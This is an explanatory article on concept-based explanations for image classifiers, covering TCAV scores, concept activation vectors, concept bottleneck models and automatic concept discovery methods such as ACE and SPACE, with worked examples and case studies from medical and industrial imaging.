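# Concept-based explanations for image classifiers and how their concept sets are selected

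## What a concept-based explanation is

A concept-based explanation accounts for an image classifier's predictions in terms of properties that people can recognise and name, such as stripes or wheels. An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train such a network by adjusting millions of internal numbers until its outputs match labelled examples, but reading those numbers reveals almost nothing about why a picture got a particular label. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed choosing a property that people already understand, finding its counterpart inside the network, and measuring how much it affects the network's predictions of a class.

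Researchers call such a property a concept, though they don't fully agree on what counts as one. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, reports that the term most commonly means a notion people can describe in natural language, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept mathematically, as a function that gives every image a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). In practice, a method needs something definite to represent the concept, such as a set of example images, a word, or a direction inside the network.

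### From a photo to a prediction

Suppose a classifier labels a photo "zebra" and somebody asks why. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), people who ask such questions usually have an alternative in mind (why a zebra and not a horse?) and want one or two relevant causes, not all of them. "Because of the stripes" would be a satisfying answer, but "because of the grass behind it" would be worrying, since the classifier might then fail on a zebra in a stable. Finding out which answer is correct requires looking at how the classifier gets from the photo to the label.

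The photo enters the network as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the intensity of red, green and blue. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and these new numbers are called the layer's activations for the photo. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the last layers that still preserve information about position produce 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 numbers, or about 100,000 activations per photo. We can treat this list as a vector, the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per activation. Each photo is then a point in this activation space, and in the later layers of a well-trained network, photos that look alike to people tend to lie close together.

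At the end, the network produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A classifier trained on the usual version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, has 1,000 classes and so 1,000 logits. A final formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

The gradient describes how a score responds to small changes. In an example from Mucsányi and colleagues, raising one pixel's red value from 232 to 233, with everything else unchanged, lowers the score for "cat" from 96.5% to 96.4%. Dividing the change in the score by the change in the pixel gives approximately one entry of the gradient. The full gradient has one such entry for every input number, and software can compute them all in a single backward pass through the network. The same calculation works for the activations of any layer, and concept methods often use it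 there.

A direction in activation space specifies fixed proportions for changing many activations together. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the zebra logit rises by 0.5 for each unit added to the first and falls by 0.2 for each unit added to the second. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the logit rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.14. If that direction represents "striped", moving a photo's activations slightly along it makes the classifier a little more likely to label the photo "zebra". A direction meant to represent a concept is called a concept activation vector, or CAV.

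Some researchers first looked for a single unit that represents a concept such as "stripe". *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), describes one such method, network dissection, which matches each concept to one filter, a unit that responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image. Later work found that a direction, which is a weighted combination of filters, represents a concept better than any single filter does.

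### Where and what

The older and more popular way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the photo according to how much each region contributed to the prediction. Grad-CAM is the best-known method for drawing one. On the zebra photo, the heatmap might highlight the animal's flank. But the same pixels show stripes, black-and-white colouring, short hair and the outline of a horse-like body, so the viewer has to guess which of these contributed to the prediction.

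*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) shows how wrong that guess can be. A ResNet-50 labelled a photo of an astronaut on the moon "shovel", and a conventional heatmap did not help explain why. The paper's concept method identified two influential patterns, which the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants". ImageNet's shovel photos often show dirt, and people who clear snow from a driveway often wear ski pants. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers chose the names by interpreting example images, and the network represents the patterns only as directions.

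Kim and colleagues tested heatmaps on a task where the right answer was approximately known. They trained networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom, sometimes the correct class name and sometimes a random word. They then used photos without words to check whether each network depended on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were. The workers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment was small and used two kinds of heatmap, but the caption had its own place in the image, so a map of locations ought to have done well.

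Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and found that heatmaps sometimes improved people's performance, but often made no difference and sometimes did harm. Heatmaps can also be combined with concept-based explanations. CRAFT draws a separate heatmap for each concept, so the viewer sees both what mattered and where it was. CRAFT significantly improved people's ability to predict a classifier's outputs in two of the three scenarios tested.

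### Four steps from candidates to an explanation

All concept-based methods extract concepts and then score the importance of each, according to *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023). Dividing this process into four steps, as in the "zebra" example below, is more useful for explaining where the concepts come from.

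1. Propose candidates. An analyst writes down what might matter: stripes, grass, hooves and dots. An algorithm can also make proposals, for instance by cutting zebra photos into pieces and grouping the pieces that look alike.

2. Represent each candidate in the network. For stripes, the analyst collects photos of striped things and a batch of random photos, runs both through the network, and finds the direction in one layer's activation space that best separates them. Grass, hooves and dots each get a direction in the same way.

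3. Score the candidates and filter them for the class. A common measure, the TCAV score, is the share of zebra photos whose zebra logit rises when their activations move slightly along the concept's direction. The analyst drops candidates with unreliable scores, and also those that matter just as much to other classes.

4. Present the result, typically as a short ranked list with scores and a few example images for each concept.

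Part of this example comes from Kim and colleagues, who scored "striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged" for the zebra class. At one layer "dotted" scored high, which would have been a strange explanation of a zebra. The result was not consistent when they recomputed the direction with different random photos, so their statistical test removed it. "Striped" ranked first wherever the directions passed the test. *FastCAV* (2025) later tested much the same three concepts and also found that "striped" influences "zebra".

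Grass and hooves are hypothetical examples, but they show why the third step has to compare classes. A classifier might respond to grass in zebra photos, but if it responds just as strongly to grass in photos of sheep and lawnmowers, grass doesn't help explain why the label was "zebra" and not "sheep". Hooves separate zebras from lions but not from horses. Of the four candidates, only stripes looks like a class-specific concept, meaning one that matters more for predicting this class than for predicting others.

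### One image or a whole class

A heatmap explains why a classifier labelled one particular photo a zebra. To learn what the classifier relies on for zebras in general, a reader has to look through many heatmaps and generalise by eye. The TCAV score describes the whole class. It is computed by measuring the classifier's sensitivity to a concept for each photo of the class, then counting how many photos have a positive sensitivity.

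Counting across a class hides which concepts mattered for each image. The 2023 framework by Fel and colleagues can also score concepts for individual images, and when they applied it to the class "espresso", the photos fell into groups. The classifier recognised some by the foam, some by the latte art, others by the cup handle, and the largest group by the coffee itself. A class-level list would contain all of these, but most of it could be irrelevant to any one photo. Likewise, a high class-level score for stripes doesn't show whether stripes influenced the classification of a particular zebra photo.

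### Existing classifiers and concept bottleneck models

The methods described so far explain a classifier after it has been trained, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. A concept bottleneck model instead has the concepts built in. It first predicts a set of concepts from the image and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents one that identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and another that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from 10 clinical findings, such as bone spurs. A user can edit the predicted concepts. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the x-ray can correct that value and see how the grade changes.

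The bottleneck reduced accuracy only modestly on the birds, where the best bottleneck model got 19.9% wrong, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the x-rays it did slightly better than the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also tried to read the bird attributes out of the ordinary network with a linear classifier, much as a post-hoc method would. The error was 9.3% per attribute, compared with 3 to 3.5% in the bottleneck models. So a post-hoc method can work poorly simply because the network never learned a clean direction for the analyst's concept.

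Bottleneck models have a weakness called leakage. The predicted concept values are often graded numbers, and training can encode extra information about the image in them. The final stage then uses this information in place of the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that this undermines both the interpretation of the concepts and the effect of editing them.

Both approaches, at least in their original forms, need somebody to supply the concepts. For tissue images, for example, the concepts are structures that pathologists recognise, such as necrosis or dividing cells. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) identifies the work of curating labels for these concepts as the drawback of this family of methods.

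### What to ask of a concept, and of the set

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) lists three properties that a concept should have. Meaningfulness requires that an example of the concept mean something on its own and that different people read a similar meaning into it. A patch of striped hide is meaningful in this sense, unlike a single black pixel. Coherency requires that examples of one concept look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. Importance requires that the concept's presence be necessary for predicting the class correctly.

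People can judge meaningfulness and coherency by looking at the example images, but finding out which concepts are important requires testing the classifier. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate importance by saying that the object itself is necessary while the background colour is not. That is true in the world, but a particular network may rely on other things in the image. In the network they studied, for example, the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. When they inspected 50 of the training photos, 48 had a jersey in them.

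They do not claim that their list is exhaustive, and all three properties apply to single concepts rather than to the set as a whole. For example, a concept set for "zebra" might contain only grass, hooves and dots. Each is meaningful and coherent, and one or two may have some importance, but the explanation would still miss the main concept, stripes. The set as a whole therefore has to cover what the classifier uses, a requirement called completeness. Kůr and colleagues express this as whether the concepts retain enough information to recover the classifier's outputs.

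The choice of concept set matters so much because an explanation can include only concepts that somebody supplied or that the method found. An analyst who tested only ball, hoop and wooden floor as concepts for "basketball" would have received three scores and a ranking that might have looked sensible, but nothing about the jerseys. Ghorbani and colleagues raise this objection to hand-picked concepts in general, arguing that the possible concepts may be unlimited and that people may fail to choose the right ones.

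Automatic discovery only partly solves the problem. The method that found the jerseys can find only concepts that appear as a patch of the image, and its developers expect it to have difficulty with more abstract ones. Discovery methods also return unnamed groups of images, so a person still has to decide what each group shows. However the candidate concepts are chosen, a concept's absence from an explanation is hard to interpret. If "grass" does not appear in an explanation of "zebra", the classifier may ignore grass, or nobody may have tested that concept.

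## Measuring how sensitive a class is to a concept: the TCAV score

An analyst may suspect that a classifier recognises zebras by their stripes. The best-known test for this is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), introduced by Kim and colleagues. It uses a trained network, example images of the concept, random images and images of the class to produce a score between 0 and 1. The analyst doesn't have to retrain the network and can test concepts that aren't among its labels. However, the test requires access to the network's activations and gradients, so it won't work on a classifier that returns only a label.

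### Finding the concept's direction

The analyst starts with striped photos and random photos, as in the earlier example. The striped photos can come from a labelled collection or an image search, and a few dozen may be enough. Broden, a labelled collection that many researchers use for this purpose, has about 50 examples per concept on average, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025). Random photos are easy to get because they can come from any large set of images.

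After recording the activations of both sets at one chosen layer, the analyst trains a second, much simpler classifier to tell them apart. It is a linear classifier, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and training produces this rule for "striped":

3a₁ + 4a₂ − 20 > 0

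A photo with activations (4, 5) gives 12, so it falls on the striped side. One with activations (1, 2) gives −9, so it falls on the other side. The boundary is the line where the total is zero. The total rises fastest at right angles to this line, in the direction (3, 4), whose components are the rule's two weights. This direction, the normal to the boundary, is the concept activation vector (CAV). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. A real layer has thousands of activations, and the boundary is a hyperplane instead of a line, but the CAV is still the list of weights.

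The CAV's direction depends slightly on which random photos are used, so Kim and colleagues refit the CAV many times and discard concepts whose scores are inconsistent.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses that concept for its prediction. The accuracy of the small linear classifier addresses the first question. If the classifier can tell striped photos from random ones using a layer's activations, the layer encodes stripes in some form. Kim and colleagues measured this accuracy on held-out photos, layer by layer. Colours were easy to separate throughout the network, while objects and people became easier to separate in the later layers. But a network can encode a concept that makes no difference to its prediction of a class, so testing whether it uses the concept requires a separate measurement.

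### From a direction to a sensitivity

For the second question, Kim and colleagues ask what happens to the zebra logit when a zebra photo's activations move a very small distance along the CAV. Let f(x) be the activations of photo x at the chosen layer, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra logit. With v as the CAV and ε as the size of the step, the conceptual sensitivity is

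S(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The middle expression is the change in the logit divided by the size of the step. The last one is the gradient of the logit multiplied by the CAV, entry by entry, and summed. They are equal because a tiny step changes each activation by ε times its entry in the CAV, and each of those changes moves the logit by its size times the matching entry of the gradient. Adding the effects and dividing by ε leaves the sum of the products. There is no need to take the step in practice, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient, and one multiplication per activation then gives the sensitivity.

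TCAV takes the derivative along a direction that represents a concept, which gives one number for each pair of concept and photo. Many heatmaps start from the same kind of derivative, but take it with respect to a single pixel.

The measurement is local, and Chen, Covert and Lee (2022) list as a drawback in *Concept-based explanations*, a set of university lecture slides, that sensitivity to small changes may not be meaningful. It would not show, for example, whether a logit that rises with the first small step then levels off. Nor would it show whether a logit that hardly responds to slightly more stripes in a photo that already has plenty would fall sharply if the stripes disappeared.

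### From sensitivities to a score

Each zebra photo has its own sensitivity. To describe the class as a whole, Kim and colleagues count the positive ones:

TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

The table works through five zebra photos with the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

| Photo | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | yes |
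| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | no |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | yes |
| 5 | (3, −1) | 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0 | yes |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. This means that for 80% of the photos, a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit. It does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the prediction, or that 80% of the zebras have visible stripes. Schnoor and colleagues explain that a score near 1 indicates that the concept mostly pushes the classifier towards the class, a score near 0 indicates that it mostly pushes the classifier away, and a score near 0.5 indicates that it has no consistent effect.

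The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Photo 2, with a sensitivity of 0.2, counts as much as photo 1, where the effect is ten times as large. The sensitivities for photos 2 and 3 are both close to zero, but only photo 2 counts, and a slightly different CAV could swap them. A concept with a sensitivity of exactly zero in every photo would score 0, the same as one that lowers the logit every time.

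Kim and colleagues acknowledged that a measure could account for the size of the sensitivities. Captum, a later software library that implements TCAV, reports two scores. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability* defines the second as the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities. In the example, that gives 4.3 / 4.5, or about 0.96. This is higher than 0.8 because the one negative sensitivity is small.

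The count can stay the same even when the magnitude changes substantially. Captum's tutorial *TCAV Image* tests "striped" on 50 zebra photos, using two different batches of random photos. At one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2015, the count was 1.0 with both batches, but the magnitude that the tutorial prints beside it was 2.20 with one and 1.08 with the other.

Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a value between 0 and 1 for each photo. A strongly positive sensitivity counts as almost 1, a strongly negative one as almost 0, and one near zero as about one half. The setting α controls how steeply the value changes when the sensitivity is near zero. With α = 1, the five photos contribute 0.98, 0.58, 0.42, 0.86 and 0.84, for an average of 0.74. Photos 2 and 3 now contribute similar amounts, as they should. As α grows, the values move toward 0 or 1 and the average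 approaches the ordinary TCAV score.

### Layers where the score can only be 0 or 1

In the table, the gradient differs from photo to photo because the layers between the chosen layer and the output are not linear. They contain units that switch on for some photos and off for others, so the same small change can have different effects.

If only a linear layer follows, the score can only be 0 or 1, because the logit is a fixed weighted sum of the activations and its gradient is the same for every photo. For example, if the logit is 2a₁ − a₂ + 3, the gradient is (2, −1). With the CAV (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 for every photo, and the score is 1. If the weights were (1, −1) instead, every sensitivity would be −0.2 and the score would be 0.

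Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, state this as a theorem. If the rest of the network computes w · a + b, the sensitivity is w · v for every image, so the score depends only on whether w · v is positive. They point out that several common designs, including ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, meet this condition at the average pooling layer, which reduces each grid of activations to its mean just before the final linear layer. Average pooling is also linear, so the last layer before it, a natural choice for an analyst, has the same problem.

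In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) applied TCAV to skin cancer classifiers. At the last layers of two of their network designs, every score was exactly 0 or 1. Captum's implementation, run with its default settings, gave exactly 0 or 1 in 95.8% of cases. Such a score doesn't depend on the images, though it can look like overwhelming evidence because every image gives the same result.

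The same effect may explain a result from endoscopy. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-152 that classifies images of the digestive tract as "normal" or "abnormal". At the last convolutional layer, the concept "polyp" scored 1 for the abnormal class in all 20 repetitions and 0 for the normal class. They considered this unsurprising because all the abnormal test images contained polyps and none of the normal ones did. But in the standard ResNet design, only pooling and a linear layer follow the last convolutional layer, so although the scores show that the polyp direction raises the abnormal logit, they would have been the same for any test images.

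An analyst can avoid the problem by choosing an earlier layer, but must then decide which one, since scores vary between layers. Aslam and colleagues instead use the constant gradient as a shortcut. One multiplication of w by v determines the score for all images, so the class images don't need to be run through the network. They compared this quick score with ordinary scores from earlier layers, measuring agreement as 1 minus the average difference. With one method of fitting the CAV, agreement mostly stayed above 0.75 up to four layers back. That may be enough for a rough check, but an agreement of 0.75 still means that the two scores differ by 0.25 on average.

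### Comparing a concept with its rivals

A CAV that separates brown hair from random photos has to pick up hair as well as the colour brown. A CAV for black hair trained the same way also has to pick up hair, so the two directions overlap, and both concepts might score high for a class that depends on hair of any colour.

For such cases Kim and colleagues propose relative TCAV, which changes only the negative examples. The analyst trains the linear classifier on brown hair against black hair, so features common to both sets don't help to separate them. With more than two concepts, the negatives for each are the examples of all the others, so the negatives for stripes might be dotted and meshed textures. The analyst then computes the sensitivity and the score as before. Captum's tutorial compares striped, zigzagged and dotted textures in this way, and "striped" had by far the highest score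 for "zebra" at all three layers tested.

Unlike an ordinary score, a relative score measures a class's sensitivity to a concept only in comparison with other concepts. If the relative direction were simply the difference between two concept directions, the relative sensitivity would be the difference between the two sensitivities. If a step towards stripes changed the logit by −0.1 and a step towards dots changed it by −0.9, the relative sensitivity for stripes would be +0.8. Stripes would get a high score even though they slightly reduce the logit, because dots reduce it more. The score therefore depends on which concepts the analyst chose for comparison.

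Storås and colleagues used the idea differently, to keep the CAV for one concept from partly representing another. Endoscopic images of polyps often also show surgical instruments, so a CAV for "polyp" might partly represent instruments. The positive and negative example sets each had 45 images, and they made sure that 20 in each set showed an instrument, so that the presence of an instrument would not help the linear classifier find polyps.

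### Checking the method against a known answer

Kim and colleagues first checked whether their CAVs represented the intended concepts. They sorted photos by how closely the photos' activations aligned with a CAV. When they sorted photos of stripes by a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the example photos of CEOs showed suits and ties. When they sorted neckties by a "model women" concept, the top three showed women wearing neckties. They also used an optimisation method to generate images that strongly activate a CAV, and the images for "knitted texture", "corgi" and "Siberian husky" resembled those things. Both checks depend on a person judging the images. The sorting also shows that a CAV picks up whatever its example photos have in common, intended or not.

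A stricter test needs a classifier whose reliance on a concept is known, so Kim and colleagues trained four networks on the captioned photos described earlier, with a different share of wrong captions for each. They judged how much each network relied on the picture by its accuracy on photos without captions.

The TCAV scores covered two kinds of concept. The image concept came from each class's photos, and the caption concept came from captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels. For cabs, both accuracy without captions and the image concept's score were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions was low in the networks trained on reliable captions. It rose as the captions became less reliable, and the image concept's score rose with it. In these two classes, the only ones for which results appear, the scores thus followed the approximate ground truth given by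 accuracy without captions.

This experiment is the strongest evidence in the original work, because its result could have counted against the method. It is also an easy case, since there were only two concepts, they occupied separate parts of the image, and the experimenters knew in advance that these were the two that mattered. Overlapping concepts, such as stripes and short hair on the same animal, would be harder to separate.

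The 50 online workers who were right only 52% of the time looked at heatmaps from two of these networks. Each worker completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of heatmap, and saw four photos per task. In more than half the conditions, the ratings either showed no significant difference between picture and caption or favoured the wrong one. The two kinds of heatmap never both led workers to the right answer for the same class.

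Kim and colleagues contrast this with TCAV, which ranked the concepts correctly. But the workers never saw TCAV scores, so the study compares people's reading of heatmaps with the output of a formula. It shows that those heatmaps communicated poorly, but it doesn't test how well people would understand the scores.

### What the first scores showed

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers then widely used. Many of the scores were relative. Some results matched common sense, with "red" mattering for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Others pointed to bias in the training photos, even though nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender or race. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept for one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", which was consistent with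 an earlier finding by other researchers.

For dumbbells, they collected only 30 photos per concept from an image search engine, and "arms" had a higher TCAV score than the other concepts. Earlier work had also hinted at this result. When researchers generated an image to activate a dumbbell unit as strongly as possible, it included an arm holding the dumbbell.

Nobody knew independently which concepts these networks relied on, so the findings support the method only to the extent that readers already believe them. The fact that fire engines are red is weak evidence that a network depends on the colour. The apron and dumbbell results are more useful because they gave developers something specific to check in the training photos.

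Concepts also mattered at different layers. The racial concept had a stronger effect on "ping-pong ball" in layers closer to the output, while textures such as stripes already influenced "zebra" in earlier layers. Kim and colleagues interpret scores near the output as measuring a more direct influence on the prediction.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also reports a small additional experiment with two images altered so that a network would label them "zebra". One was little more than random noise. The network was at least 99% confident in both labels, but the images' TCAV scores had a different distribution from those for real zebra photos. The paper suggests that an unusual pattern of scores might serve as a warning of such manipulation, but doesn't claim to provide a working defence.

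### Diabetic retinopathy

In the medical example, the network graded photos of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. Grades ran from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). The concepts were signs that doctors look for when they grade these photos, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment.

At level 4, the scores agreed with the doctors' criteria, because the signs that indicate this level scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. At level 1 (mild disease), microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but so did a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2 (moderate disease). The network's mistakes were consistent with these scores, since it often graded mild cases as moderate. The specialist who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give the level 2 sign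 less weight at level 1.

The disagreement was more informative than the agreement at level 4, because it linked a known type of error to a sign that a doctor could name and suggested what to correct. But Kim and colleagues did not correct the network to see whether the errors disappeared, so the link remains a plausible hypothesis. They also consulted only one specialist.

### How researchers use TCAV now

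These experiments date from 2017 and 2018, and their networks are long out of date. TCAV is still used as in the retinopathy case, to audit a trained classifier for a concept that an expert already has reason to ask about. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* describes TCAV as suited to such hypothesis-driven auditing, but warns that the result depends heavily on the quality, number and diversity of the example images. *TPCAV* adapts the method to networks that make predictions from genomic data, and Wenkmann and Garreau list extensions to video and to explaining single predictions.

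The survey *Deep Learning Interpretability in Neuroimaging* retells the retinopathy case and adds that medical imaging researchers have not explored concept-based explanation extensively, possibly because users have to supply a set of example images for every concept.

When Storås and colleagues showed their TCAV scores to five gastroenterologists, three responded positively and two negatively. One thought the scores helped check whether the network was using the right patterns, while another thought they contained too little information. Storås and colleagues concluded that none of the explanation methods they tried was ready for clinical use, but that the methods could help developers.

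In the researchers' own audit, TCAV also failed to detect that the network depended on instruments. The concept "instrument" did not pass the significance test, but when they pasted instruments into images that had none, accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%.

Rahman and colleagues measured how often this kind of audit succeeds. They trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one of four visual signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular pigmentation. They paired the training images so that the other signs they measured were nearly balanced. An audit of each classifier should therefore rank its target sign first. Their own implementation of TCAV ranked the target sign first for 11 of the 16. It failed on all four vision transformers, a newer type of network, and on one of the twelve ResNets. Captum's version, with default settings, failed on all three classifiers they tried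 it on.

As an alternative, they generated skin images with more or less of a given sign and observed how the classifier's output changed. This method found the target in all 16 cases. The comparison somewhat disadvantages TCAV, because many of its scores came from layers where only 0 or 1 is possible, and concepts that tie at 1 cannot be ranked. Rahman and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the implementations and layers they studied.

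## Finding candidate concepts in the images of a class

TCAV can score only the concepts that an analyst supplies. Unsupervised concept discovery instead searches photos of the class for recurring patterns, so nobody has to list or label concepts first. The best-known method is Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which Ghorbani and colleagues used to find the basketball jerseys. Like ACE, many later methods split photos into pieces and group the pieces, but they change how one or both steps work.

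### Cutting up photos and grouping the pieces

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to the Inception-V3 classifier on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, they took 50 training photos and followed six steps.

1. Segment the photos. An algorithm called SLIC divides each photo into segments, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It does this three times, producing about 15, 50 and 80 segments, because large segments tend to capture objects while small ones capture parts and textures.

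2. Resize the segments. Inception-V3 accepts images of only one size, so ACE enlarges each segment to that size and fills any empty space with grey.

3. Embed them. The network processes each resized segment, and ACE records the activations at a late layer called mixed_8. Segments whose activations lie close together count as similar. Earlier layers match colours and textures better and later ones match objects better, and this layer was the best compromise.

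4. Cluster them. The k-means algorithm starts with 25 provisional centres, assigns each segment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats until the groups settle. Each cluster is a candidate concept.

5. Drop outliers. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest each centre, then discards clusters that come from too few photos or contain too few segments.

6. Rank the remaining clusters by TCAV score, using each cluster's segments as the example images for that concept.

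The fifth step removes most of the segments. Fifty photos yield about 7,250, and 25 clusters of 40 can hold only 1,000. A cluster is kept if its segments come from more than half of the photos, if it has more than 100 segments, or if it has more than 50 segments and they come from at least a quarter of the photos. These sizes presumably refer to the clusters before trimming. Ghorbani and colleagues tried other clustering algorithms, then chose k-means and these settings because they gave the best results.

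In its last two steps, ACE discards clusters that come from too few photos and uses TCAV to score how important the rest are to the prediction. Asphalt appears in almost every photo of a police van, so it forms a large cluster and ACE keeps it as a candidate. The TCAV scores then indicated that asphalt was unimportant to the prediction, while the lettering "Police" was important. Grass that appears in only one photo can also form a cluster, because its segments all look alike, but ACE discards it before scoring.

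Some of the rankings were less predictable. For "carousel", the lights mattered more than the seats, and the same set of rankings placed the jerseys above the ball. *FastCAV* later repeated part of the work with a faster way of computing CAVs and found similar concepts. For "lionfish", stripes again ranked first, with a TCAV score of 0.78, compared with 0.73 with the usual CAVs.

### Testing the discovered concepts

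Ghorbani and colleagues first tested whether the segments in a cluster belong together. About 30 people picked the image that didn't fit from sets of six. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts from Broden, the hand-labelled collection. With 15 questions of each kind, that difference is less than half a question per person. This suggests that ACE's clusters are about as coherent as hand-labelled concepts.

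In a second test, 30 people saw four segments from one concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time. They agreed less on how to describe it in one word, with an average of 56% giving the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

To test how important the discovered concepts were, Ghorbani and colleagues assigned the segments of 1,000 new photos to them, then added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores. With only the top five concepts, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the photos it had previously got right. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much of each photo the five concepts covered, since deleting most of an object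 would lower any classifier's accuracy.

They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, which is misprinted in the paper as 0.001%. For some classes, then, the network can recognize the class from patches of zebra skin or basketball jersey, even when they aren't arranged like a zebra or a player.

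### Where ACE breaks down

ACE cuts out each segment, stretches it and surrounds it with grey, so the resulting image looks unlike anything in the training set. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, argue that the network's response to such an image may not reflect how it handles the same pattern in a real photo. They also point out that SLIC finds segment boundaries without using the network, so a segment need not correspond to anything the network treats as a unit.

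The same distortion can affect the TCAV scores. ACE uses whole photos as the random images, so the linear classifier can tell a concept's segments from them partly by the segments' grey borders or blurred detail. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, call this comparison flawed because it may measure the importance of the resizing rather than of the concept.

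Resizing also discards scale. A tiny hole and a large one can look almost identical after ACE enlarges both to fill the frame. This hardly matters for zebras, which appear at many sizes in photos, but it can matter in a factory, where the camera is fixed and the size of a hole may determine whether a part is defective.

Finally, the outlier step favours common concepts. If six of the 50 zebra photos show a safari vehicle and the classifier relies on it in those six, ACE will probably drop the vehicle for appearing in too few photos, although a developer would want to know about it. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, add that nobody can tell how much information these steps lose, because there is no way to work back from ACE's clusters to the network's predictions.

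Ghorbani and colleagues also acknowledge that some clusters make no sense to people, although none of these ranked in the top five for any of the 100 classes. They note that other clusters look like duplicates. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts with similarly high scores, and it is unclear whether the network distinguishes them or the clustering split a single concept.

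### Keeping features at their original size

SPACE cuts each image into a grid of square patches and uses Grad-CAM heatmaps to keep the most important ones, typically the top 10%. Instead of resizing each patch, it fills an image of the required size with copies of it. If a patch is a fifth of the image's width, five rows of five copies fill the frame, and a small hole in the patch stays small. SPACE makes its random comparison images in the same way, so the tiling doesn't distinguish the two sets. It also replaces k-means with a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.

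Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared SPACE and ACE on images from industrial quality control. One case was a real production line for cast metal parts, where most defects were pinholes, small pores in the metal. The classifier had 100% test accuracy. The important concepts SPACE found included pinholes, but also a yellow line along an edge and some letters on the back of the part. None of the three ACE runs found a concept specific to pinholes, so an analyst using ACE might have concluded that the classifier relied only on the yellow lines.

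The lines and letters were a problem. An expert at the company explained that the defective parts had come from a different mould, with a slightly different shape and different identifying letters. The classifier had partly learned to recognise the mould, which would not help once both moulds produced good and bad parts. Its perfect test accuracy did not reveal this, because the defective parts in the test photos also came from the different mould.

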